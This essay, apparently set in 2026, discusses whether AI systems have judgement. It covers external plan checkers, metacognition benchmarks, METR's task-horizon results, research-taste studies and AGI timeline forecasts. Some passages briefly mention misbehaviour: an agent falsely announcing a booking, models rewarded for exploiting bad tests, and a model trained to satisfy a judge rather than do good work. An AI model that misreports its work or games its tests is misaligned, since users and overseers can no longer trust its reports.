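Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of the work on disguised Blocksworld problems, proposed in 2024 that a language model shouldn't check its own plans. In his scheme, called LLM-Modulo, the model generates a plan and a separate program tests it against the rules. If the plan fails, the next prompt includes the reason, for example that step 4 tries to lift a block with another on top of it. The loop ends when a plan passes or the limit on attempts is reached. The model may help people write the rules, but only the separate program checks whether a plan follows them.

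If the checking program is correct, every plan that passes is valid, however unreliable the model is. But the program can't make the model produce a good plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of the disguised ones, because it rarely proposed a plan worth testing.

Programmers have had tools that check their work for decades. When an agent runs the code it has written, a crash shows that something is wrong, and the error message usually gives the line where the program stopped, which is often, but not always, near the mistake. The proof checker Lean does the same for proofs, so it can catch a gap even if the author overlooks it twice.

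These checkers test only what somebody has written down. A booking program can pass every test and still get the date wrong on flights across the Pacific if no test includes such a flight. The same weakness affected the solver that rearranged too much of the disrupted trips and the Lean code that missed a paper's main theorem.

An agent that can check its work still has to decide to do so. The agent that announces a booking when the airline has no reservation could have checked the database. zxsimon notices a better habit in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which now often makes a claim, says it should find evidence, and then looks for it. This is his own experience, without counts, but it is consistent with Astra writing a program to test its predictions about a maze game. These agents chose to use outside help to find their errors, which in practice is often as good as noticing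 the error unaided, and more reliable.

### Rare mistakes and false alarms

Where no perfect checker exists, an imperfect one may still help, but less than its accuracy suggests. Take a model that gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and a checker that catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
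| Right answers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 flagged answers (43%) are wrong. Right answers are so common that the 5% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of wrong answers that are caught. The checker is still worth having, because only 0.4% of the answers it doesn't flag are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers before checking. Anyone who reviews the flags by hand reads 84 answers instead of 1,000.

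If the model rewrites every flagged answer itself, the outcome depends on how often it spoils right answers that were flagged by mistake. If it fixes 80% of the flagged mistakes, or about 29, and spoils 10% of the 48 flagged right answers, the total number of mistakes falls from 40 to about 16. With the same number of fixes, the total falls only to 35 if it spoils half of those right answers, and rises above 40 if it spoils two thirds. GPT-4 had this problem in maths in 2023, when so many of its first answers were already right that a review could spoil far more answers than it could fix.

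A smaller share of the same checker's flags are correct as the model improves. If 400 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 390, of which 360 would actually be wrong. If only four were wrong, it would flag about 53, of which three or four would actually be wrong. A second check of the flagged answers would remove most of the false alarms only if the second checker made different mistakes from the first, and models often make the same mistakes.

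### Tests of metacognition in 2026

Researchers have published many tests of metacognition this year but few firm results about the strongest models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey from July, concludes that it isn't yet clear when or how far language models can monitor and control their own thinking. In August, Akinrele and colleagues were more negative, describing both the detection of reasoning failures and self-correction as unreliable. But they were reviewing earlier studies, and what Huang's team found in 2023 no longer held for reasoning models by 2025.

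Some of the new tests measure less than the word "metacognition" suggests. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, compares models' confidence with their correctness in five ways, and calls these calibration tests, not a validated scale of metacognition. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) examines decisions that carry risks, where a system has to judge its own reliability and also regulate its actions. A calibration score measures only the judgment, and a model can judge correctly and carry on anyway, as Haiku's farm shows.

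Burnell and colleagues ran their competition for new tests on the data science site Kaggle. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also reports that users of the forum Hacker News claimed another winning entry was obviously AI-generated.

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, gives an idea of how well models performed in April. It tested seven models on 100 questions, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.48. The top two never claimed to be completely certain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so most often, 27% of the time. Because the scale is new, it is unclear whether 0.58 is a good score, so the ranking is more informative than the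 scores. All seven models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2, so these results may be out of date.

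## Judgement where no test can settle the answer

Judgement is the ability to choose well when success is slow, costly or impossible to check. The airline needs it to decide whether to fly to Reykjavik. A doctoral student needs it to pick a research question, because a bad choice can waste three years. A philosopher needs it to weigh an argument, and a journal editor needs it to decide whether a correct result matters. The scientific version is commonly called research taste, which *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try.

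Inference and planning start from a given question or goal. If a supervisor tells a student to find out whether a certain drug slows tumours in mice, she needs planning to arrange the experiments and inference to draw a conclusion from the data. Neither shows whether the drug was worth three years of her time. Judgement overlaps with these abilities, since a long proof also involves choices about what to try next, but a proof checker eventually shows whether those choices worked.

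### Why automatic rewards favour checkable work

The way developers train reasoning models is a good reason to expect the models to be worse at judgement than at mathematics. DeepSeek's method needs a program to grade 16 attempts at each question. Testing 16 short programs can take seconds, but to train research taste the same way, a developer would need to pursue 16 research directions until each succeeded or failed, which could take years.

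Luck makes the training signal worse. Suppose one kind of project pays off 30% of the time and another 20%. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, it should be about twice its standard error. With n projects of each kind, that means

0.10 = 2 × √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n)

which gives n ≈ 148, or nearly 300 finished projects to learn one fact about which kind to prefer.

A model rewarded for something quicker to measure, such as experts' ratings of its proposals, learns to write proposals that get high ratings, which may not be the ones that work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a blind comparison in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When other researchers carried the ideas out, the models' advantage disappeared. Replacing the experts with a language model doesn't solve the problem, because models asked whether a proposal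 is sound are strongly biased towards approving it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that there may not have been the same speedup in work whose results are harder to check. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, but it had too few early results to be confident.

Some people who accept all this predict that skill will carry over from checkable tasks to judgement. An agent proving a theorem has to decide which idea to try and when to abandon it, so rewarding finished proofs also rewards those decisions. Habits can also spread between subjects. Tsui trained a small model on examples that were almost all unrelated to maths, and it got better at correcting mistakes in maths.

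The opposite prediction is that the skill won't carry over, because a checkable task comes with the question and the standard of success already chosen. Training doesn't reward a model for noticing that a question is dull or that a test measures the wrong thing, and it may even reward the model for exploiting a bad test.

If the first prediction is right, scores on tests of judgement should rise as models improve at maths and code, and if the second is right, they should stay roughly flat. Rising scores wouldn't prove that skill had carried over, though, because developers also train models directly on people's ratings.

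### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks that a program could score. Understanding AI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on what the model could do. On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

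The trend on checkable tasks had not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

Both figures are uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, the working-week figure should be two and a half days, but the doubling time would not change. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were too high, the trend would also look steeper than it is.

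In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

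METR acknowledges that it has only a few judgement tasks, which matters for a result of zero. If a model fails all n of its tries, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for ten tries and 3% for a hundred. So ten useless designs in a row wouldn't rule out that a model produces a useful one one time in four on average. How often a human researcher's designs would pass also matters, since researchers discard many of their own ideas.

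The philosophy result is harder to interpret because an argument about ethics has no answer key. The standard has to rest on somebody's opinion, and a model can fall short of it by reasoning badly or just by disagreeing with that opinion. This is less of a problem for the designs, because METR's staff know what they need from a test.

The gap on test design may be narrowing. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". If none of the newer designs were useful, the bar must be lower than good enough to use. The improvement is evidence against the prediction that judgement will stay flat. But two verbal grades don't give a rate of progress to compare with the 3.6-month doubling, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

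### Judgement and ordinary work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reported that the company's models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

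Results for different kinds of work suggest that judgement doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI estimated a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Tests can check much of that code, whereas monitoring requires noticing when something looks wrong. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, though. An agent with good judgement can also fail at real work because it doesn't know the company's systems.

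The same caution applies to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which calculated that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee. Both results are good reasons not to equate benchmark scores with usefulness at work, but neither isolates judgement as the cause of the gap.

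People still make the main choices in AI research. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading labs that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. The labs may just be cautious, so this is only weak evidence that agents couldn't do it.

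Research can speed up a lot under this arrangement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), with no visible bottleneck. If people were still choosing the directions, the speedup shows only that a lack of judgement in AI hasn't yet held research back much. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks" but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

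### Choosing which experiment to run

Kanke found a way to test research judgement without waiting years. He gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked each model to propose five small experiments per paper. The model stated what result would count as success for each experiment and estimated its probability, then ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate agents tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, so he could check whether the model had ranked the best one first.

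The models were good at proposing experiments. Three other AI judges found 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

There was much less evidence that the models could choose between their own ideas. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written first. A model may write its best idea first and then learn little from comparing it with the others. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast the results about as accurately as the model that had read the code and searched the literature.

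With only seven papers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Language models did all the judging, and two of the three judges were also among the six contestants. Kanke did not have human researchers propose experiments from the same papers, so the results don't show how AI compares with people.

The proposals were often predictable. About 44% appeared on lists of obvious next steps that the models wrote after reading only the paper, and just 5% opened a direction that the paper hinted at. For one paper, all four of the larger models, working alone or as a team, wrote down the same experiment first. If many laboratories relied on these agents, they might spend a lot of money running the same study.

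### Predicting what researchers will do next

Zhong and colleagues compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Agents based on six models wrote the proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A human paper got credit under a heading if at least one similar proposal matched it there.

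Rare matches counted for more. If a fraction p of human papers had a match among other human papers under some heading, its weight was

w = −log₂ p

A heading got a weight of 1 if half the papers had a match on it, and a weight of 4 if only a sixteenth did. Agreeing on a detailed plan therefore counted for more than both being, say, a new benchmark.

The AI proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The human level is itself low; in machine learning systems, for example, human papers scored only 13.6% when compared with one another. The agents often worked on the same problems as people, for the same reasons, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that AI can do the work but can't find a good question.

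A brilliant proposal might match nobody's paper, so agreement with other researchers isn't the same as taste. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most of them probably weren't overlooked opportunities. But the experts judged the ideas before anyone had tried them, when expert ratings are least reliable.

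The ranking of models is another reason to treat the score carefully. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 matched between 4.3% and 6.0% of human ideas in the reported settings, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 matched between 1.4% and 2.3%. The older model probably doesn't have two or three times as much taste, so the benchmark may partly reward conventional proposals. Some of the models tested were also their makers' small, cheap ones, so the results may not apply to Astra or Fable.

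*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) has more encouraging results. It treats citations as the research community's feedback and trains a model to judge which papers will have more impact. The model also did well on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on, and it kept its advantage when the compared papers had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics. A second model, rewarded during training according to the first model's judgements, proposed ideas that were judged likely to have more impact than those of strong language models.

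This shows that people have left a usable record of their taste, so slow feedback doesn't entirely prevent a model from learning it. But citations measure attention, and researchers also cite fashionable or mistaken work. The second model has a more serious problem, because it learned to satisfy a judge and would score high on judged impact whether or not its ideas were good.

Predicting a paper's impact is also easier than deciding what to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) separates forecasting an outcome from choosing a particular project's next direction. A forecaster compares ideas that others have already written down, while researchers in the middle of a project have to think of the options themselves, and the best option depends on what they have tried and what resources they have.

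### Posing problems as well as solving them

Mathematics is the best place to separate judgement from problem solving, because AI is now so good at solving problems. Elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, are a recent example. The point x = 3, y = 5 lies on this curve because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating the process gives infinitely many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points like this one needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite set of special ones. This curve has rank 1.

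Before Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, the last increase in the record rank had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude needed only days, Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. On October 17, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

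In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column presented the contest as an example of AI's current limits. The searches behind the new records used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and no list of record curves can settle that, because the latest record might always be the highest possible rank. AI did very well at finding record curves, but people had supplied the goal and the main method. The same is true of plenty of good human mathematics, so the episode is better evidence of how AI was used than of what it can't do.

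To pose a good conjecture, a mathematician has to find a statement that is probably true, hard to derive from what is known, and worth proving. Computers can generate endless true statements, including trivial ones such as that (1.29, 0.383) lies on the curve above. A proof checker can confirm that a statement is true, but it can't test whether the statement would explain anything. OpenAI gave its models roughly 4,000 problems before October, and someone had already considered each one interesting enough to pose. The 372 results are therefore evidence about solving problems, not choosing them.

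AI can choose approaches, as OpenAI's models did when they applied Roman Sauer's favourite trick to two distant problems. Kanke's agents also chose their own questions, some of which were not obvious and had some value. The claim that AI has no originality is therefore too strong. We have no comparable evidence of an AI posing a conjecture that mathematicians then reorganised their work around, but such recognition usually takes years, and models this strong have existed for only months.

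Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of better understanding because nobody could do it without new insight. Other mathematicians would then simplify the solution over years of talks and discussions, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem no longer shows that anyone understands more.

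The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to what the companies' race does to mathematics. Their declaration doesn't prove that AI lacks understanding, although some people cite it as proof. It does explain why the number of solved problems is a poor measure of judgement, since a proxy that works well for people can fail for a very different kind of solver.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on results that no individual fully absorbs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but objects that universities have long rewarded the number of papers instead. He also asks why anyone should assume that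 AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay bad at everything else mathematicians do.

One answer to Doğan is that understanding is hard to reward automatically, but some parts of it can be tested. A developer could have a model explain a proof to students and measure how many new problems they can then solve. This would be slower than running a proof checker but much faster than waiting for a textbook. Finding out whether a whole theory was worth developing would still take decades.

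### One ability or several?

Kanke's results suggest that judgement is several abilities. These are the figures for the four larger models when each worked alone:

| Model | Sound, valuable and new (average out of 5) | Beyond the paper and not obvious (total) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 21 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 20 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 2 of 30 |

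Opus 5.5 came first on one measure and last on the other. The reviewers also recommended a larger study more often for the two Claude models' experiments than for the two OpenAI models'. So even in the narrow task of proposing a cheap experiment, having unusual ideas and having ideas worth following up seem to be different skills. Each pair of models shares a developer and training data, so this comparison is less informative than one between four independent models would be.

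"Judgement" may also just mean whatever no one has learned to measure. People used to call choosing the steps of a proof "insight", but they are more likely to call it "search" now that a program can check the result. If every choice stops counting as judgement as soon as someone finds a way to score it, AI will by definition always lack judgement.

The definition used here avoids part of this problem because it depends on how hard success is to check, not on whether AI can achieve it. An airline's new route will take two years to assess even if a model is excellent at choosing routes. But anyone who claims that AI lacks judgement still has to specify the choice, such as ranking five proposed experiments, and say who decides which ranking was right.

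## From a missing capability to a forecast of general intelligence

People who say that AI lacks judgement, memory or some other ability often conclude that AGI must be a long way off. With C standing for the ability, the usual argument is:

1. AGI needs C.
2. Today's systems lack C.
3. Known methods won't supply C soon.
4. So AGI is far off.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Long-term memory is a good test case for the argument because it was the clearest gap in GPT-5's scores in 2025.

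An AGI would have to do what people do with their memories, such as managing a traveller's bookings for a year. It might do this by keeping notes in a file, much as people use a calculator to multiply large numbers. Musser points out that language models can already use other programs for tasks they do poorly. But a tool replaces an ability only if the system uses it well. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with its own notes than when the harness preserved its reasoning, so being able to take notes didn't fully make up for a lack of memory.

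It is also easy to misjudge what today's systems lack. A tester who had seen only Astra's lower score might have reported that it couldn't learn unfamiliar games reliably, but its result with a different harness would have refuted that the same week. Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies have released. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that the companies have stronger models internally and run them with far more computing power. A list of gaps based on public models may therefore already be out of date when it is published.

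The claim that known methods won't supply C soon is the hardest to support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence of what researchers believed, but it doesn't establish the claim. Scaling up means using more data and computing power, and developers can also change the method. They had only recently begun to train models to reason, which probably explains most of the later jump in planning scores. Someone could therefore doubt that scaling was enough and still expect AGI within five years.

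Knowing how long a problem has been open doesn't help much either. Researchers worked on planning for half a century, and then language models caught up with a leading planning program within about three years. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his Tesla seemed able to do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability. Some gaps close quickly and others don't, and it is easy to remember only the examples that fit one's own forecast.

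Even a correct list of missing abilities doesn't show when AGI will arrive. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named several abilities that AI lacked and in the same interview said AGI was probably three to five years away. A sceptic on an internet forum found this incongruous and proposed forecasting each missing ability separately, expecting that most people would then give later dates for AGI. They probably would, but partly because they would mistakenly treat the abilities as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five abilities a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is 17% (0.7⁵) if they are independent, but 70% if a single advance would supply them all. Models' scores on different benchmarks have tended to rise together, so assuming independence would probably make AGI look too distant.

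### Three lists of what was missing

Hassabis's list was short. The forum sceptic wrote a longer one, some time after 2023, and claimed that language models had made no progress on any of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took a different approach in December 2024. They chose ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. This table groups all three lists by ability:

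| Hassabis | Forum sceptic | Marcus and Brundage | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | – | Turn any written proof into a form a program can check | Shown in mathematics, less clear for causes in messy data |
| Hierarchical planning | Hierarchical planning | Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Shown where the rules are explicit, weaker in messy work |
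| Long-term memory | Learning continually after training | – | Only with notes, long contexts or similar workarounds |
| Consistency across tasks | Reliability | Write biographies without invented facts, and legal briefs without invented cases | Much improved, but even the best models fail some easy questions |
| – | Generalisation, and learning from few examples | Learn almost any new video game within hours | Shown in small games with fixed rules |
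| – | Learning from video | Follow the plot of a new film; do the same for a novel | Unclear, and models still make many mistakes with pictures |
| Inventing hypotheses | – | Make a Nobel-level discovery; write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay | AI has solved famous problems, but people posed most of them |

AI has improved most at reasoning and planning since the lists appeared. The sceptic's claim of no progress is now wrong about planning and very hard to defend about generalisation, because models could not have memorised the proofs of 2026 or the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Memory and invention remain the clearest gaps. Hassabis's test for invention is whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, and nothing AI has done so far clearly meets that high bar.

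Marcus and Brundage's list has the advantage of naming results, so nobody has to argue about whether a system "really" plans. But it is less precise than it looks. One task is to formalize any proof. AI has translated many new proofs into Lean, but some of that code left out the source paper's main theorem, so two people could easily disagree about whether AI has completed the task.

### Why new gaps keep appearing

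When AI passes a test, critics often name something else that is missing. *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion of the AI 2027 forecast, includes the objection that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they knew about. If so, forecasts that count only known gaps will tend to be too early.

A plausible explanation is that people who do well in a programming contest usually have many other skills that the contest doesn't test, such as remembering last month's decisions or asking when an instruction is unclear. Employers can therefore learn something from a person's result, but a model can win without those skills. So some programmers who would lose to a model on every benchmark could still do their own jobs better than the model could. Nobody realised how narrow the benchmarks were while only people were taking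 them.

The reply in the same discussion is that older benchmarks were generally easier to recognize as ones AI could solve while still being nowhere near general intelligence, though the person replying conceded that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. A new gap can also be much smaller than the old one. In 2023 critics pointed to four-digit multiplication, and in 2026 they point to choosing research questions. Critics could find another gap each year even if AGI is close, unless the gaps stay the same size.

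### Was Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year.

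Neither man said what he meant by AGI, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that this definition depends on what labour markets happen to reward. OpenAI has also used "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans and at what. Astra's status differs a lot from one definition to the next:

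| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Can do an open-ended range of things it wasn't directly trained for (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, and so did the language models of 2023 |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| Scores 100 across ten domains of human ability (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score, and memory would probably cost it points |
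| Beats the median person in all ten faculties (a demanding profile in DeepMind's framework) | No full test |
| Manages eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown |
| Learns from far less text than today's models (Bach) | No |

The evidence on economically valuable work is mixed. Brockman emphasised that Astra can fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. But AGI Society lists OpenAI's own score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, next to 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. An office worker who failed more than a quarter of such computer tasks would need a lot of supervision, however fast they were. It would also be a mistake to credit Astra with everything OpenAI has achieved, because a stronger internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof and Astra was only used to formalise and check it.

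Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra failed a few easy questions on Humanity's First Exam. But people failed some of them too, so a few silly mistakes can't rule out AGI.

Astra therefore meets a definition based on breadth alone but fails one based on efficient learning. No one has run the tests needed to judge it against the definitions in between. Most of those in the dispute agreed about Astra's published results but disagreed about what "AGI" means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

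### Does the weakest ability set the limit?

People who agree on a definition of general intelligence and on a system's scores could still disagree about how much one weak ability matters. The average score is a fair guide to what the system can do if its strengths offset its weaknesses, but if every task needs every ability, its weakest ability limits what it can do.

The choice can change a forecast by years. Take an imaginary system with scores of 100 for inference, 90 for planning, 80 for consistency and 40 for judgement, and suppose that people score 90 on each. Every ability below 100 gains five points a year:

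| | Inference | Planning | Consistency | Judgement | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 77.5 | 40 |
| After 4 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| After 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97.5 | 90 |

The system's average ability reaches the human level after four years, but its weakest ability takes ten. A forecaster who uses the average will therefore announce AGI six years before one who uses the minimum, even though they agree on every number in the table.

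Neither rule fits all work, because jobs differ in which abilities they need. People can also supply the ability that AI lacks. Suppose 80% of a researcher's hours go to work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other 20% to choices that only a person can make. The same project then takes 28% of the original time:

0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28

so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup couldn't exceed five, because the human choices would still take a fifth of the original time. A missing ability can thus prevent full automation and still allow AI to speed up the research that might eventually supply it. Forecasts that focus on AI research depend heavily on this possibility.

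### Benchmarks and gaps

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. Their main milestone before then was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

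AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to estimate when a system could handle real work at the best AI company. One extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", explicitly accounted for missing abilities. It first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and then how long it would take to get from there to a system that could handle the real work.

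To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose AI saturates RE-Bench at the start of 2026. At the current pace of research, AI would need 12 more months to handle longer projects, 6 to handle larger codebases, 9 to work without quick feedback and 3 to become cheap enough. That totals 30 months, so the superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2028. If AI meanwhile doubles the pace of research, closing the gaps would take 15 months and the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2027.

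Forecasters who use this method have to state which abilities they think are missing, and readers can replace any estimate they disagree with. But few of the estimates rest on data. The forecasting company FutureSearch used the same method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* and reached a median of November 2033. The method also needs a complete list of missing abilities, which is unlikely if new gaps keep appearing. The AI 2027 team later accepted a critic's point that its RE-Bench forecast fitted badly with its own time-horizon trend, and that the method might be better without RE-Bench.

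### One number instead of a list

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the method in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "automated coder", so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The forecasts then moved earlier again. These are the median dates of two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

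| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The model initially measured how much capability was missing by the time horizon an automated coder would need, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

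Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

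log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

and gives May 2028. The result depends strongly on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With an uplift of 1.1 the same calculation gives October 2029, and with 4 it gives autumn 2027.

This model doesn't require a list of missing abilities, because an AI that made engineers 20 times as fast would have closed the gaps that matter or found ways around them. The model therefore accounts even for gaps that nobody has thought of, provided the trend continues. If one necessary ability stopped improving, forecasters using the model wouldn't know until the trend broke. Lifland's August forecast has a wide 80% range, from June 2027 to October 2070.

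### What METR found at Anthropic

In November METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research more than the group had expected. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October, putting in roughly the hours of two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

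The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

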